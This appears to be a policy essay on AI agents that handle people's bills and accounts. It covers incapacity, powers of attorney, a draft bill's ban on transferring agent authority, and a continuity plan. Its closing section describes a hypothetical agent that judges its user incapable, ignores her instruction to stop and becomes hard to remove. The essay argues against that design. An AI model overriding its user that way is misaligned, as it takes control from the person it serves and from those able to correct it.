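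Getting access to an agent may be harder than proving the legal right to it. A daughter with a valid power of attorney may be unable to persuade the provider's help desk to let her into her mother's agent, even though a son who knows the password can control it without legal authority. Most American states have a law on representatives' access to digital accounts, but it generally requires the power of attorney to expressly mention the content of electronic communications. It is uncertain whether conversations with an AI agent count as electronic communications. A person signing a power of attorney now would do well to name the agent and its records in it.

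The recent proposals for loyal AI agents do not solve this problem. Genasci Smith and her co-authors do not propose what should happen once an agent infers cognitive decline, and Lange explicitly leaves dependency settings unresolved.

### The ban on passing authority on

The June draft forbids an agent from transferring its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The recipient must owe the user the same duties.

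Under the draft, each user would have to agree before a provider could sell access to their data or bank accounts. This protection is valuable when a provider fails, because an agent may have access to both and a bankrupt provider would be tempted to sell that access. Under Embodied's terms, children's data would pass to any buyer of the company, which would then decide how to use it.

A user who has lost capacity cannot agree to the transfer. The buyer's agent would have no authority to pay her bills, even if it was honest and her whole family wanted the transfer. The draft makes no exception for this, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* mentions none in describing the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill as introduced in July doesn't mention guardians or attorneys, but a short summary could leave them out.

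The clause does not stop a human attorney from taking over, because the attorney's power comes from the woman herself, not the agent. The attorney could probably also authorise a new agent on her behalf, but a cautious provider might insist on hearing from "the user". She could try to authorise a future transfer while she is well. Naming a particular successor might be specific enough, but agreeing to "any future owner" almost certainly would not be. It is less clear whether her authorisation would still be revocable once she could no longer revoke it herself.

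The ban also has gaps for capable users. If an investor buys the provider's shares, the same company still operates the agent, so there may be no transfer for the user to approve. The clause does not clearly cover a provider that replaces one of its models with another, as OpenAI did.

Congress could fix the main problem by allowing an attorney, guardian or deputy with suitable powers to give or revoke the authorisation. It should also let the agent keep paying a short list of existing bills while that person considers the transfer. The draft already sets up a government working group on fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but limits its task to preventing harm to businesses and the government. That task should also include preventing harm to users who have lost capacity.

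### A continuity plan

When setting up an AI agent, a user could prepare for the agent's failure and for their own loss of capacity. The plan in the table combines Lange's proposals for notice and portable records with safeguards from guardianship law.

| Part of the plan | If the agent fails | If the user loses capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Named human successor | Takes over the tasks or chooses another agent | Takes over decisions, under a power of attorney |
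| Payments already due | The bank pays a fixed list | The bank pays the same list, and the agent makes no new contracts |
| Portable records | Show a new agent what to pay and when | Let the successor trace past spending |
| Notice to a trusted contact | 90 days before a planned closure, or immediately after an unexpected failure | When spending changes sharply or the user stops responding |
| Test for stopping | The agent has lost access or cannot confirm its payments | An attorney or court instructs it to stop, or nobody can explain unusual spending |

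The successor needs legal authority, which a user cannot give a daughter just by entering her name in an app. The provider should say this clearly during set-up and ask whether a power of attorney exists. A second successor is worth naming, since the daughter may fall ill too.

The bank should hold the list of payments, because a default that runs on the provider's servers will fail when they do. The list could cover rent, insurance and electricity, and allow increases of up to 10%. If a monthly electricity bill rose from 140 to 150, the bank would pay it, but a bill for 210 would wait for the successor. If the bank learns that its customer has lost capacity, it may restrict the account until someone with legal authority appears, which is another reason to arrange the power of attorney early.

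A successor mainly needs the payees, amounts, contracts and renewal dates, in a form that other software can read, so portable records need not include every conversation. The provider should send an updated copy every month to a place the user has chosen, because a bankrupt company may have nobody left to answer a request for the records.

A trusted contact receives information but gains no power over the user's money. American brokerage firms already have to ask customers for such a contact, whom they can call about suspected exploitation or a customer's health. The contact may be the person exploiting the user, so the user should choose the contact while she is well and be able to name two people who do not live together.

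### When the agent judges its user

An agent that reads someone's messages and sees every payment may notice signs of dementia before the family does. It should not decide whether its user has lost capacity, because odd spending has many innocent explanations. For example, a woman who orders the same coat three times may be confused, or she may be buying for her daughters.

Even an accurate detector of incapacity would raise many false alarms, because most users have capacity. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 users cannot manage their money. If the agent identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 1,800 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a telephone call, but not if it freezes someone's account.

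The provider also has a financial interest in how it judges a user's capacity. If it charges a monthly fee, it loses a customer when it reports that she can no longer use the service. If it fears a lawsuit, it may cut off elderly users who are merely eccentric. Lange argues that the developer is making a judgment when it distinguishes a user's impairment from a genuine preference. He suggests that independent reviewers could check such judgments, and that the developer should not make the final decision.

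An agent that suspects its user has lost capacity should therefore only reduce its own power. It could pause new contracts, continue the bank's list of payments and ask the trusted contact to speak to her. A doctor could then assess her, and if she disagreed with the result, a court could decide. The agent should never use its suspicion as a reason to ignore her when she tells it to stop. She might be wrong to dismiss it, but the mistake would do her little harm because her essential bills are on a separate list at the bank. An agent that could declare her incapable and carry on would be harder to remove than any human guardian, who needs a court order to take charge.
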